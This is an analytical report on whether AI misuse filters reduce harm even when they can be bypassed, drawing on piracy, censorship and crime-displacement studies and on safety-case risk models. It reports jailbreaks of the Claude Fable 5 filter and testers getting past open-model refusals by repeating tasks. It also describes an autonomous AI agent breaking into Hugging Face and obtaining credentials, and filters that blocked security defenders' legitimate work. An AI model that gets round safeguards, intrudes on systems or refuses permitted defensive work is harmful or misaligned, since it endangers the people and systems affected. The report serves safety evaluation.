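| Progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before launch | UK AI Security Institute, as reported by Anthropic | Anthropic acknowledges the progress, but the jailbreak was incomplete |
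| Fable 5 "liberated" shortly after launch | Pliny the Liberator | Unverified, and Anthropic disputes it |
| A workaround that opened the model's full cyber abilities | Fox Business | Unverified, and the outside reviewer's account contradicts it |
| A technique that identified some vulnerabilities in code | Amazon researchers | Anthropic confirmed it and classed it as minor |
| A technique for Claude Opus that worked in 90% of attempts | The criminal who sold the hacking tool | Unverified, from someone with a product to sell |

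Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Timm and colleagues found none in their automated search in July, but the search covered only fixed attacks. A private group could also have found one and kept it secret.

Outsiders brought the three best-documented cases to light. Amazon reported its own finding, the hacker announced his, and researchers at the security company Cato Networks found the criminal's posts on the forum. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's own monitoring, because when a company detects an attack and closes the account, outsiders learn of it only if the company publishes the case. Discoveries by outsiders are therefore overrepresented in the public record.

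Almost everyone who described the Fable 5 bypass had something at stake. Anthropic had filed to list its shares, and a finding that its safeguards had failed could have harmed it badly, so it had a strong reason to call the bypass minor. The officials had to justify an unprecedented order against a company they were already in conflict with. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem, but it has declined to discuss what it told the government.

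Fable 5 had been public for only four days when it went offline, and Anthropic was keeping all of the model's traffic for 30 days. The company could have searched those records for Amazon's technique and published how many accounts had used it, how often it worked, and what those users were trying to do. It included none of this in its 30 June announcement. Evidence that a few hundred programmers had used the technique by accident while repairing their own code would support Anthropic's view of the bypass far better than its assurances do. The officials' alarm would look more reasonable if a single account had used it to search a stranger's software for flaws.

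## Natural experiments with blocks on websites and apps

Researchers who study blocked websites can often see where people go next, which AI companies mostly can't. Market research companies pay volunteers to install software that records the sites they visit, which covers the blocked sites, the alternatives, and some of the tools for getting around the block.

These blocks are also easy to bypass. When a court orders internet providers to block a site, the site stays online. People can reach it through a copy at a new address or through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. They can also look for the same material on an unblocked site. If such a weak barrier still changes what a population does, a barrier can be useful even when it is easy to bypass.

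A block starts on a known date, but a plain comparison of before and after can mislead, because viewing habits also change with the seasons and with new services. Researchers therefore subtract the change in a comparison group that the block affected less or not at all:

effect = (change among affected people) − (change in the comparison group).

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the block. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the block, but not whether they would have kept doing so without it.

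### One pirate site, then 19, then 53

In spring 2012, British courts ordered six internet providers with 98% of the market to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. The same providers had to block 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) compared the three waves of blocks in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*.

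The blocks covered almost the whole country, so there was no unaffected region to compare against. The researchers compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, since a person who had never visited a site lost nothing when it was blocked. For 2014, they had individual records for 24,620 people over seven months. For the two earlier waves, the tracking company released only averages for ten groups of people, whom it had grouped by how much they used the sites before the block.

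The table gives average monthly visits per person among the heaviest users in each wave, for the three months before and three months after the month of the block.

| Sites blocked | Blocked sites | Other pirate sites | Paid streaming sites | VPN sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | 231.2 → 11.7 | 95.6 → 114.6 | 2.7 → 2.0 | 0.6 → 1.7 |
| 19 (2013) | 51.5 → 5.0 | 14.9 → 9.4 | 3.9 → 6.8 | 0.1 → 0.7 |
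| 53 (2014) | 84.7 → 15.6 | 179.2 → 62.1 | 1.0 → 3.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |

After the 2012 block, heavy users of The Pirate Bay turned to other torrent sites, which help people download files from one another. For each extra monthly visit a person had made to The Pirate Bay, their visits to other torrent sites were 0.22% higher than they would otherwise have been. Visits to VPN sites also rose, but there was no lasting increase in paid streaming. Danaher and colleagues conclude that blocking a single dominant site is unlikely to change what people do.

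In the raw counts, the heaviest users' extra visits to other pirate sites replaced less than a tenth of the visits they had stopped making to The Pirate Bay, and their recorded visits to all pirate sites fell from about 327 a month to 126. Part of this drop may be seasonal, because light users also visited other torrent sites less that summer. A person can also download several films in one visit, and the records may have missed some copies of The Pirate Bay at new addresses. The figures are good evidence that people switched sites, but not that switching fully replaced what they had lost.

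They also put an upper limit on how many people used a VPN to get round the blocks. The tracking software ran on people's own computers, so it would have recorded visits to blocked sites even through a VPN. Among people who had used the sites regularly, visits fell by roughly three quarters or more in every group and every wave. Visits through VPNs therefore amounted to at most about a quarter of the earlier total, and some of the visits that continued probably came from customers of small providers that had not been ordered to block anything. However, people who care enough about privacy to pay for a VPN may be unlikely to join a panel that tracks them.

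The two larger waves did increase visits to paid streaming sites. Affected users made 8% more visits after the 2013 block than they otherwise would have, and 7% to 12% more after the 2014 block. In 2014 they also made fewer visits to pirate sites that were still available, but Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of that fall because heavy users' visits had already been declining slightly.

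The 7% to 12% increase for legal services was small in absolute terms, at roughly one extra viewing session per affected person every four to six months. These people had been visiting the blocked sites about six times a month, so most of the lost visits did not turn into paid streaming. Some may have turned into DVD purchases or free legal viewing, which the study could not measure.

### Why blocking many sites might work better

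A person who loses access to one pirate site may already know another. If 19 are blocked at once, that person has to find a replacement, learn to use it, and risk picking up malicious software. Danaher and colleagues think this extra effort explains their results. In 2013, visits fell at the remaining cyberlockers, which store files on central servers, but not at the remaining torrent sites. Some of the blocked sites were lists of links to files in cyberlockers, and without those lists the files were still there but much harder to find. The difference between cyberlockers and torrent sites is evidence against another explanation they considered, that a large block frightens people by suggesting that the authorities are getting tougher, because fear should have reduced piracy of every kind.

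This is a good argument, though the torrent figures are shaky. Heavy users had started moving to other torrent sites before the 2013 block began, possibly because they had heard about the court case. This earlier rise in the use of other sites could have hidden a fall caused by fear.

Legal alternatives to piracy also became better known between 2012 and 2014, as the number of blocked sites grew. Netflix had opened in Britain only four months before the Pirate Bay block. Three waves of blocking are too few to separate the effect of fewer pirate sites from the effect of better legal services. Blocking 53 sites had no clearly larger effect on paid streaming than blocking 19. The records stop three months after each block, so they don't show whether people later returned to piracy through new sites.

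The researchers' university programme receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which benefits from findings in favour of blocking. Brett Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that the arrangement guarantees his right to publish whatever the results. The team's finding that the 2012 block brought legal services no lasting gain lends his claim some support.

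### Piracy in the Netherlands and Germany

Dutch courts ordered providers to block The Pirate Bay too. In *Baywatch*, Poort, Leenheer and colleagues studied the effect by surveying consumers and monitoring BitTorrent, the file-sharing system that the site served. A small group of people downloaded less from illegal sources or said they had stopped, but the share of the Dutch population that downloaded from them did not change. According to TorrentFreak (2014), a court relied on these findings when it lifted the block.

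The share of people who download can miss large reductions, because somebody who goes from 50 illegal films a year to five still counts as a downloader. The choice of group also matters. Techdirt's *Empirical Data Suggests That Website Blocking Is A Useless Weapon Against Infringement* (2012) reproduces Joost Poort's comments on an early survey. The block was irrelevant to about 75% of consumers, who did not download illegally or had already stopped. Only 5% said they had begun to download less, which Poort called "not a shockingly large effect". If that is 5% of everyone surveyed, it is one in five of the people the block could have affected. But people may also tell a survey that they have cut down when they haven't.

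Young people seem to have been especially hard to deter. Copyright Evidence's *Wesselingh, Cristina and Tweeboom (2013)* summarises a Dutch survey in which young people's downloading did not change significantly. Many already used other sites, and many users of The Pirate Bay had found a way round the block.

On 8 June 2011, German police went further than blocking and seized kino.to, a site of links to pirated films and television that had 79% of the German market for pirated streaming. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) followed 5,000 internet users in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain throughout that year. The last three countries made a good comparison group because almost nobody there had used kino.to.

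Piracy among kino.to's former users fell by about 27%. The fall would have been much closer to the site's 79% market share if they had not switched to other sites. Visits dropped most in the first five weeks and then partly recovered. Users who already knew other pirate sites increased their visits to them more than people who had used only kino.to, as one would expect if the effort of finding a replacement matters. Across all German users, piracy fell by just 4.5% relative to the other countries. Legal viewing did not increase overall, at a time (2011) when European viewers had no flat-rate service like Netflix.

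The seizure also drew attention to piracy among people who hadn't been interested in it. Among Germans who had never used kino.to, those who read news about the seizure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. Most of the effect came from articles that named other pirate sites or said that viewers faced no legal risk. The 35% was calculated after adding one to each person's weekly clicks, so for someone who had made no visits it means only about a third of a click a week. The sample included only 100 of these readers, and some may have read the articles because they were already looking for free films.

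Six months later, one surviving site and one newcomer each had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. Police would then have had to seize several sites to have the same effect.

### Free tools that few students used

In the piracy studies, people who give up may be unable to bypass the block or may not care enough to try. An experiment in Beijing separated these two explanations. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, randomly assigned 1,800 university students either to carry on as usual or to receive 18 months of free access to tools that bypassed China's internet censorship. For four months, some of the students with tools also got small incentives to visit blocked Western news sites.

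Nearly half of the students who received only the tools for bypassing censorship never used them. Among those who did, almost none spent time on blocked foreign news sites. The tools were free for these students, and even the most expensive services cost only about $25 a month, but most of the students did not want the blocked content enough to look for it.

The incentives changed that, and students who got them kept reading foreign news after the payments ended. By the end of the experiment, about 23% of these newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. Chen and Yang argue that fear of the government was not the main obstacle, because a small temporary reward would not have removed it. They think students had underestimated how valuable the news would be. Fear may still have played some part, because the researchers recorded the students' visits to foreign sites, and four months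 without trouble could have reassured the students.

News spread only weakly between students. If a student read about a censored event on a foreign site, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. From results like these, Chen and Yang calculate that the censorship could still work even if far more students had free access, because so few would use it. If every student also had the incentives, the information would reach all of them.

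### The day Instagram went dark

On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people in mainland China used. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) found that the block led millions of them to get tools for evading censorship.

The researchers collected about 419,000 Instagram posts from September and October that were tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone who posted from there after China blocked Instagram had to be using a VPN or a similar tool. They also collected 2.3 million location-tagged posts from Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009, to see whether new users were joining. They used Hong Kong as a comparison because its internet was outside the firewall. Because users who tag their location are not typical, the researchers also checked app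 downloads and visits to Chinese-language Wikipedia pages.

Download charts are consistent with this account. The day after the block, four of the 50 most popular free iPhone apps in China were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. Users of one forum at times posted several new VPN tutorials a minute.

Hobbs and Roberts call the result a gateway effect. People got a VPN because they missed their photographs, but a VPN opens every blocked site, and many of them soon joined Twitter and Facebook. Some began to follow political topics they had ignored before. This differs from the better-known "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. With a gateway effect, use of the newly blocked site still falls, because some people don't bother with a VPN, but use of sites that were already blocked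 rises.

The protests may explain part of the rise, since people could have wanted a VPN to read about Hong Kong. Crises have increased VPN use without any new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2020) found this effect during the pandemic in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, and VPN downloads also jumped after the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin, according to Stanford FSI's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. But the tutorials were on a forum for people who wanted Instagram back, so the protests are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

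### What decides the outcome

Whether users had substitutes explains much of the difference between these cases. Kino.to's users could move to a similar site within weeks, most easily if they already knew one. The larger British blocks removed many obvious replacements while legal services were improving. Instagram had no close substitute for people whose friends and pictures were there, which drove them to bypass the block. A lack of substitutes can therefore help or undermine a block, depending on how hard the block is to bypass.

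Besides money, bypassing a block takes time to learn and carries a risk of punishment. About 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for a bypass tool at the time of the Beijing experiment, although prices were low. Governments can make bypassing more difficult. China's authorities temporarily cut off some of the cheaper VPNs during political meetings, and Apple's removal of VPNs from its Chinese app store in 2017 made them harder to get, as the Open Technology Fund notes. The fund also lists a low risk of punishment as one of the conditions under which blocks backfire.

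A sudden block interrupts a habit, so many people look for a way round it in the same week and can teach one another. People who have never used a site have no habit to restore, which may explain why most of those who joined Twitter after Instagram was blocked had not done so earlier, during the five years Twitter had already been blocked. Blocking a site suddenly rather than gradually makes little difference if few people cared about it.

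Demand probably matters most. The Beijing students mostly didn't use the tools they had, while Instagram's users found tools for themselves. According to the Open Technology Fund, so many people in Vietnam learned to get round a block on Facebook that the government found the block futile.

People can get around laws that require age checks on pornography sites in similar ways. An adult who doesn't want to show identification can switch to a site that ignores the law, or use a VPN to appear to be somewhere the law doesn't apply. Visits to the sites that comply could therefore fall steeply with little change in total viewing, so a study also has to measure traffic to other sites and VPN use. Filters that parents install at home are hard to evaluate for a different reason, which is that parents choose whether to have one, and those who do may have younger children or stricter rules. In a simple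 comparison of homes with and without a filter, differences that existed beforehand would look like effects of the filter.

### Where the comparison with AI filters fails

Averages are a reasonable guide to the harm from piracy, because one person watching a hundred illegal films does about as much damage as a hundred people watching one each. But they are a poor guide to the harm from weapons. In the 2014 British panel, the 122 people who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month cut their visits by about 82%, in line with most other groups. They still made almost 16 visits a month, more than twice as many as the average affected person had made before the block. That would be a good result for a film studio, but an AI company would have little reason to be pleased if its filter had the same effect on the few people most determined to build a weapon.

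Determined people are also the most likely to learn how to get around a block. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay increased their visits to VPN sites the most, while much of the blocks' success in these studies came from casual users who gave up. On AI services, the casual users who give up may never have been dangerous.

Dangerous users would be very hard to study in the same way because they are so rare. If one person in 100,000 wanted help with a weapon, a panel of 24,620 people would probably contain none.

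Website blocks and AI filters also work differently. An internet provider blocks an address, and a VPN gets round the block by hiding the address from the provider. An AI filter runs on the service itself and checks what the user writes, so changing the apparent country of the request doesn't help. A VPN also opens every blocked site, and repeated use takes no extra money or effort. Only a universal jailbreak is comparable, and even that stops working if the company finds it and retrains the filter. Bypassing an AI filter should therefore take more effort per use than bypassing a website block, at least on a service that repairs its filters quickly.

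Filters that judge content can stop legitimate use by mistake, a problem that blocking addresses mostly avoids. A court that orders a block names the sites, so people who use other sites don't notice. An AI filter also stops honest questions that resemble harmful ones, as biologists and programmers found with Claude Fable 5. Some of these people had been getting such answers from earlier models, which puts them in much the same position as Instagram's users in 2014. If they learn a jailbreak for their work and then share it, the filter will have created its own gateway effect. Companies could check for this by measuring how often users whose questions were blocked by mistake later try known jailbreaks.

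Substitutes also vary more in quality for AI services than for pirate sites. A pirated film is the same on every site, but a weaker model may give a wrong answer to a chemistry question, so someone who leaves a filtered service for an unfiltered one may not get equal help. On the other hand, people who lose a pirate site may settle for a legal service such as Netflix, and part of the benefit in the British studies came from people who switched to legal services. AI companies can't count on that with their most dangerous users, because no legal service will satisfy someone who wants to poison people.

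## Whether filters that can be bypassed reduce total misuse

A filter's effect on total misuse depends on how many misusers get past it, how many of the others switch to another tool, and how much harm they can do with that tool. Nobody has measured all three for an AI service, but there is some evidence on each.

### A model of total misuse

As in the earlier formula, b is the share of misusers who get past the filter. Here d is the share of blocked misusers who move to another tool, even a worse one, and u is the harm they can do with that tool, as a fraction of what they could have done with the guarded system. If misuse without a filter counts as 1, the misuse that remains is

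b + (1 − b)du.

All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | b | d | u | Remaining misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly strong filter, weak substitute | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 28% |
| Same filter after a jailbreak becomes public | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 84% |
| Filter that nobody can bypass, weak substitute | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Fairly strong filter, weak substitute, nobody gives up | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 46% |
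| Fairly strong filter, substitute as good as the guarded system | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 55% |

In the first row, 10% of misusers get through, 45% switch to a tool that is 40% as harmful, and 45% give up. Making the filter perfect would only reduce remaining misuse from 28% to 20%, because the filter can't affect what people do with other tools. If the substitute became as harmful as the guarded system, remaining misuse would nearly double, to 55%. Once a filter is fairly strong, changes in other companies' tools can matter more than further improvements to the filter.

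A public jailbreak triples the remaining misuse until the operator closes it. The average for the year is about 33% if that takes one month and 56% if it takes six.

The model so far gives every misuser equal weight. Suppose instead, again for illustration, that experts are 5% of misusers but would cause 80% of the harm without a filter. Suppose also that experts get through the filter 90% of the time, everyone else gets through 5% of the time, and nobody switches to another tool. About 9% of misusers then succeed (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05), so successful misuse falls by about 91%. But 73% of the harm remains (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05), so harm falls by only 27%. The operator could truthfully report that the filter had stopped nine in ten misusers while most of the harm continued.

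The result also depends on how much harm the experts would do without AI. Suppose misusers cause 100 units of harm when the service has no filter, and that experts cause 80 of those units but would have caused 60 of them anyway. The service is then responsible for 40 units, and the filter prevents 21 of them, slightly more than half. A useful estimate therefore has to compare the filtered service with both an unfiltered service and no service at all.

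### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a method for making both comparisons in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes between arguing that a model can't give dangerous help and arguing that controls prevent its misuse. Clymer and colleagues assume a model that would be dangerous without safeguards, so their case has to rest on the controls.

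The example concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts in the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers try to get the guarded assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has completed after a given amount of time. When a tester would have lost their account, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty instead of banning them, because bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get round the identity checks that stop banned users from returning. The developer then estimates E(r), the total time a person needs to get past the safeguards on r requests.

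The next step is to estimate how many people would put in that much extra time. Experts judge how many attempts novices make each year (a), how much damage each success would do (D), and how long people are willing to keep trying. They also estimate how the chance of success grows with time, both for someone without the assistant and for someone with an unguarded version. The expected damage per year is

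R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) is the distribution of how long attempts last. The safeguards affect the result only by causing delay. If a novice makes Q requests a day, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

A novice using the guarded assistant can reach the same chance of success as one using the unguarded assistant, but only after spending the extra time E(r). The assistant's uplift is the risk with the guarded version minus the risk with no assistant.

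A simplified example with invented numbers shows how delay reduces risk. Suppose 100 novices start a project each year, and each has a 10% chance of success once an assistant has answered 60 of their requests. At two requests a day, this takes 30 days without safeguards, or 80 days if getting past the safeguards adds 50. If 60 of the novices would persist for 30 days but only 15 would persist for 80, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 6 a year to 1.5. If novices without the assistant would succeed 0.5 times a year, the guarded assistant adds one success a year, compared with 5.5 for the unguarded one.

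Clymer and colleagues also want the developer to keep testing after release, because the public may find jailbreaks that the red team missed. Testers would search social media and black markets for techniques, as a real misuser could. If the estimated risk was on course to exceed a preset limit, the developer would have a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

One simulation tested whether a month is fast enough to repair safeguards after a universal jailbreak suddenly makes them useless. Risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices who started or sped up their projects still needed time to finish them. The one-month deadline and the simulation's inputs were illustrative, so the three-month delay is not a forecast. But for slow projects, a quick repair can prevent most of the harm from even a complete failure of the filter.

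### Where the safety case is weakest

The testing produces measurements, but many of the other inputs are expert guesses. Hardly anyone has data on how many people try to build a weapon each year or how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of its assumptions are false. They suggest using cautious inputs to compensate, but warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms.

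The method also assumes that blocked people keep making the same requests in the same order, only more slowly, which leaves out displacement. If E(r) is large enough, the method gives a novice with the guarded assistant a lower chance of success than one without it, so the uplift is negative. In reality, a person can stop using an assistant that isn't helping. A developer could correct this by using the higher of the two chances at each point in time, and by counting other AI tools as available to people without the assistant.

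Another assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. A widely shared jailbreak could lead more people to attempt misuse, and a filter with a strong reputation could deter some people from trying. The simulation also leaves out these effects, because it keeps the number of attempts the same after the jailbreak appears.

Time may also be the wrong measure of the barrier. In Anthropic's bounties, the tester who got every answer past the exchange classifier spent 100 hours, or about 12 eight-hour days. That would be a short delay for someone prepared to work on a weapon for a year. The filter protects against such a person mainly if they lack the skill to find a jailbreak or can't tell when they have a correct answer. Most of the bounty's testers never found a complete jailbreak, so the risk estimate depends heavily on how the developer combines the few successes with the many failures.

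Finally, the method works poorly for harms that take only a few requests. A person who can do serious damage within days of finding a jailbreak will have finished before a repair that takes a month is complete. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. The method also leaves out experts, who cause most of the harm in the weighted example above, so the developer has to argue separately that the assistant wouldn't help them enough to matter.

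### How many blocked people go elsewhere

Criminologists have much more data on displacement than AI researchers do, because critics of crime prevention often argue that a burglar who finds one house locked will try the next. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews the evidence on situational crime prevention, which makes particular offences harder or riskier, for example with better locks or lighting.

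Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, which contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. They found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell among targets the project didn't protect.

The 26% counts observations rather than offenders, so it does not estimate d. An observation could show displacement whether a tenth of the offenders moved or all of them did. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the percentages should be used only as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers started with more than 200 evaluations, about half of which had not examined displacement.

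Later reviews of policing and other crime control found that displacement is often limited. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that benefits were more likely to spread to nearby areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covered 43 quasi-experimental studies of medium-sized and large areas and also found that displacement was not common.

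These results are good evidence that not everyone who is blocked finds another way, but they are less useful for choosing a value of d for AI services. The policing reviews mainly measured whether crime moved to another place, which can mean travelling to an unfamiliar area. Someone blocked by one chatbot can open another in a minute. The piracy studies are closer to this case, and in Germany many users of a seized site had switched to others within weeks.

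Diffusion of benefits could also happen with AI services. A person banned by one company might assume that the others are watching for the same behaviour and stop trying to misuse any AI service. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### How many give up after a refusal

The closest published figure on users giving up comes from the pornography site Pornhub. From February 2021, the site showed a warning to UK users whose search terms suggested an interest in sexual abuse images of children. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that referred them to an anonymous support service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) evaluated the project in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*.

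According to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the support service, a single warning was enough to stop further searches of this kind in 82% of the sessions that triggered one. Some users went on to search for legal pornography, and others left the site. Scanlan and colleagues also found a statistically significant fall in such searches over the course of the project.

The 82% doesn't measure how many people gave up, because some of those who left may have searched on another site. It also counts sessions, not people. Pornhub identified a session by a cookie in the user's browser, so one session could cover months, but a person who returned in a different browser would start a new one. Some people may have searched by accident or out of curiosity and would have stopped without a warning, but the researchers couldn't tell how many because they had no data from before the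 warnings began. *reThink Chatbot*, a presentation of the results, notes that the effect weakened over time.

The project suggests that people often stop trying on a service after it refuses them once. If AI users behave similarly, filters probably stop a large share of casual misuse. No AI company appears to have published a comparable figure, although companies have the records to calculate one. They could report how many users reword a blocked request, how many change the subject and how many stop using the service, with separate figures for requests that human reviewers judged harmful.

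### How good the substitutes are

Some blocked users will try another company's hosted model, which FAR.AI's results suggest may take little effort to jailbreak. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a more lasting substitute because nobody can withdraw them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. This is the latest general estimate on its *Open-weight models* page. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

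The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag would then be nearly eight months. But the article also notes that testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals, so the private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap.

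*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, directly compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on cyberattack tasks. On 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technical person with little security knowledge to those that need an expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models.

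Safeguards barely hindered these tests. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused, but the testers got past this by repeating the task a few times. The open models also cost less to run. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI thinks its testing may slightly underestimate the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It also warns that the results apply only to cyber capabilities and don't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later jointly tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The Decoder's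 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without objection, but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks.

By its developer's account, the next GLM model narrowed the gap further. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws. In October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 6–7 months behind the best closed models on its cyber index. Epoch's figure is the better guide because it combines several tests and comes from outside the company. But a model six months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 for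 each of six releases.

The value of u depends on the kind of help sought, so it can't be read directly from a lag in months. It is close to 1 for help that an open-weight model can already give, but may be close to zero for help that only the newest closed models can give, until an open model catches up. A filter on a new model therefore has its largest effect in the first months after release. With b at 0.1 and d at 0.5, it would prevent 90% of the misuse while u is zero. Once u reaches 1, it would prevent 45%, entirely because some people give up without trying the substitute.

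Some people misuse open models. Axios mentions research that found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But this doesn't show that filters drove the attackers to open models, because they may never have tried a filtered service.

### The case for friction

Supporters of imperfect filters expect friction, the extra time and trouble that a filter causes, to stop most misusers. The Pornhub evaluation and the crime reviews support this view for casual misuse, as do the studies of censorship and piracy in which many people didn't bother to get around a block. Supporters have less evidence that friction stops people with a strong motive, but it can still help if it makes those people easier to catch.

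Suppose a project needs 30 harmful answers, and each message has an independent 1% chance of leading the company to its sender. Someone who gets every answer on the first attempt has a 26% chance of being caught. Someone who needs four attempts per answer sends 120 messages and has a 70% chance of being caught. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a filter can help stop someone who eventually gets past it, provided that the company monitors failed attempts and acts on them. The benefit disappears if the attacker has a universal jailbreak that works every time.

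This part of the argument is weaker if blocked users switch to open models on their own computers, where no AI company has records of what they do. If the open model is nearly as good, blocking a person may prevent little harm, and the company may lose the chance to detect them. This is a reason to combine filters with quiet monitoring of suspicious accounts, at least where good substitutes exist.

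Friction can also give defenders time to prepare, which is how AISI describes the lag between closed and open models. During that lag, security teams can use the most capable closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar help without safeguards. A filter that holds for only six months could still prevent a great deal of harm if people fix the most serious flaws in that time.

### The cost to legitimate users

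Critics think filters mostly burden honest people, while the few dangerous users bypass them or go elsewhere. Their best-documented case is from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a commentary on the incident, reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of actions and got access to some datasets and credentials.

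Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the large amounts of real attack code the team had to send. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the company did not name the commercial model it had first tried.

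The case is a clear example of displacement, though the user who switched models was a defender. It supports the critics because the filters blocked people who were responding to an attack, and because the open model was good enough to replace the commercial ones for that job. If defenders can switch this easily, capable attackers presumably can too. However, Hugging Face is an AI company with the skills and hardware to run a large model itself. A small hospital under attack or a novice attacker might have had no substitute.

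One case can't show how often filters obstruct defenders. Those obstructions also have to be weighed against the harm the filter prevents, which depends on how many blocked misusers switch to other tools and how harmful those tools are. In the earlier example, a filter flags 95 harmful and 500 harmless exchanges in a million. If half of the blocked misusers switch to a tool 40% as harmful, the filter prevents the equivalent of 76 harmful exchanges and blocks between six and seven harmless ones for each. If all of them switch to a tool 90% as harmful, it prevents the equivalent of only 9.5 and blocks about 53 harmless ones for each.

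The critics' argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same help and open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed models. The argument that filters help by slowing users down is stronger for weapons projects by novices, who need many correct answers and can't easily spot a weaker model's mistakes. But the cybersecurity results don't establish how well open-weight models can substitute for filtered ones in biology or chemistry, and evidence on that could change the assessment for those fields.

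Even the harshest critics don't necessarily want to remove filters altogether. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests. The disagreement is mostly about dual-use work, where vetted access could make filters less of an obstacle for honest users without opening the model to everyone. Approval would have to be quick, though, because a company under attack can't wait days. Defenders' access also matters to the friction argument, because the months of preparation that filters provide are much less useful if the same filters keep defenders from using the best models.
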